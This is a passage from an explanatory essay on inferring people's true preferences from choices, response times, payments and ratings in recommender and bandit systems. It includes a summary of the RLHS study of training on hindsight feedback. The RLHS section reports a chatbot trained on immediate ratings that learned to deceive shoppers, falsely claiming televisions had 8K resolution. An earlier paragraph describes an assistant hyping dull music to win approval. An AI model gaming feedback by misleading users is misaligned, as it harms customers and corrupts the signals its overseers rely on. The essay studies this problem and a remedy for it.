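Even a system that also sees the rewards can misuse this information. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) considers clinical trials in which doctors can see which treatment a patient took and how it turned out. Crediting each outcome to the treatment taken can speed up learning, but patients don't depart from recommendations at random, and an algorithm that ignores this loses its guarantee that regret per round will shrink to zero. In the music example, the listener might ignore a folk recommendation and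 play jazz only on evenings when she is in the mood for jazz. Her enjoyment on those evenings would overstate how much she would enjoy jazz on an ordinary one. The paper's solution runs several ways of using the information side by side and uses a second bandit algorithm to learn which works best.

Observing what a person chooses after rejecting an option requires no effort from her, but it may reduce her privacy. A shop assistant can see which other item she takes from the shelf, whereas a music service would need data showing that she had switched to a rival app or a book.

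### A precise measure of a wrong estimate

All of these signals depend on what the listener believes when she decides. After one dull piece, she estimates the utility of jazz at 3, though its true utility for her is 7. The radio has a utility of 5, so she believes the gap is −2. In the drift-diffusion model, she then rejects jazz 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units of time on average. From 100 timed decisions, the service would estimate the gap at −2 with a standard error of about 0.14, although the true gap is +2. (This ignores what she would learn from the one or two pieces she would play by accident.)

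Asking how much she would pay doesn't help, because she would pay to keep the radio on and the amount would accurately reflect a mistaken belief. If the service sees that she chose folk instead of jazz, it correctly learns that folk ranks higher in her current estimates, but that ranking is also misleading about her true utilities.

A payment can even be misleading about her estimate if she values what she would learn. In the earlier example, she expected fado to be worth 4, and what she would learn from it was worth another 1.25, so she would give up as much as 0.25 points to hear it tonight. A service that took this as a measure of expected enjoyment would put fado at 5.25 instead of 4.

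Training on response times or stated payments is also risky when the system can influence her beliefs. If an assistant describes a dull jazz album as thrilling, she will say yes faster and say she would pay more. Developers who train it on either signal reward it for raising her expectations, whether or not the music is good.

### Feedback after the experience

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) test this danger and a possible remedy in *RLHS*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers, people usually give their judgements straight after a conversation. At that point they can only predict how things will turn out, and their prediction depends partly on what the model has just told them. Liang and colleagues instead ask for the judgement after the person has seen the outcome, which the model's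 words can no longer change.

The main setting is a shopping assistant. For example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can learn about three options only by asking a chatbot. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays 1,000 when another suitable option sells for 500 gets 0.5.

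For training, a larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback. When the chatbot learned from immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one case it falsely told the customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. When it learned from feedback given after the simulated outcome, both ratings and utility rose.

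Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. The participants rated the service immediately, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and returns served as the measure of regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
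| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer one chatbot to the other. But customers of the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between these customers' immediate ratings and their true utility.

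This is strong evidence that people's ratings improve once they know how things turned out, but weaker evidence about tastes. The researchers told each participant what to look for, so participants could be wrong about the television but not about what they wanted from it. They were more like Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado cream, than like a listener who misjudges how much she would enjoy jazz. A simulation can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but it can show that a listener would enjoy jazz only if it already includes her true utilities, which are what the service is trying to find.

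To reveal her tastes, she therefore has to try things and then report how much she liked them. In the first example, a report after round 1 would have told the service that she rated jazz a 3. One dull piece could mislead the service as easily as it misled her, but the service would know that her low rating rested on a single piece. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2 points, a 95% interval around that one report runs from −1 to 7, so the service would have good reason to offer jazz again.

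Reports take more effort from the listener than the other signals do, because she has to stop and answer after the music ends. The Kuaishou figures showed that few people bother, and those who do may be the ones who felt strongly. Komiyama and Noda note that learning from ratings has widely recognised weaknesses. A listener may rate a piece against what she expected or against the last few she heard, which gives a service a reason to promise little or to play something dull first. Some consequences, such as those of career advice, take years to appear, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of events.

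People can't report on an experience they didn't have. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. If the chatbot had wrongly talked one of them out of buying a good television, that person had no new reason to lower the chatbot's rating.

If the listener reported every reward and played whatever the service offered, the service could use an ordinary bandit algorithm and skip BAIR's long first phase. But that works only if she keeps playing jazz while she still believes she dislikes it. The service would have to persuade her, pay her, or offer her two unfamiliar pieces and let her choose.
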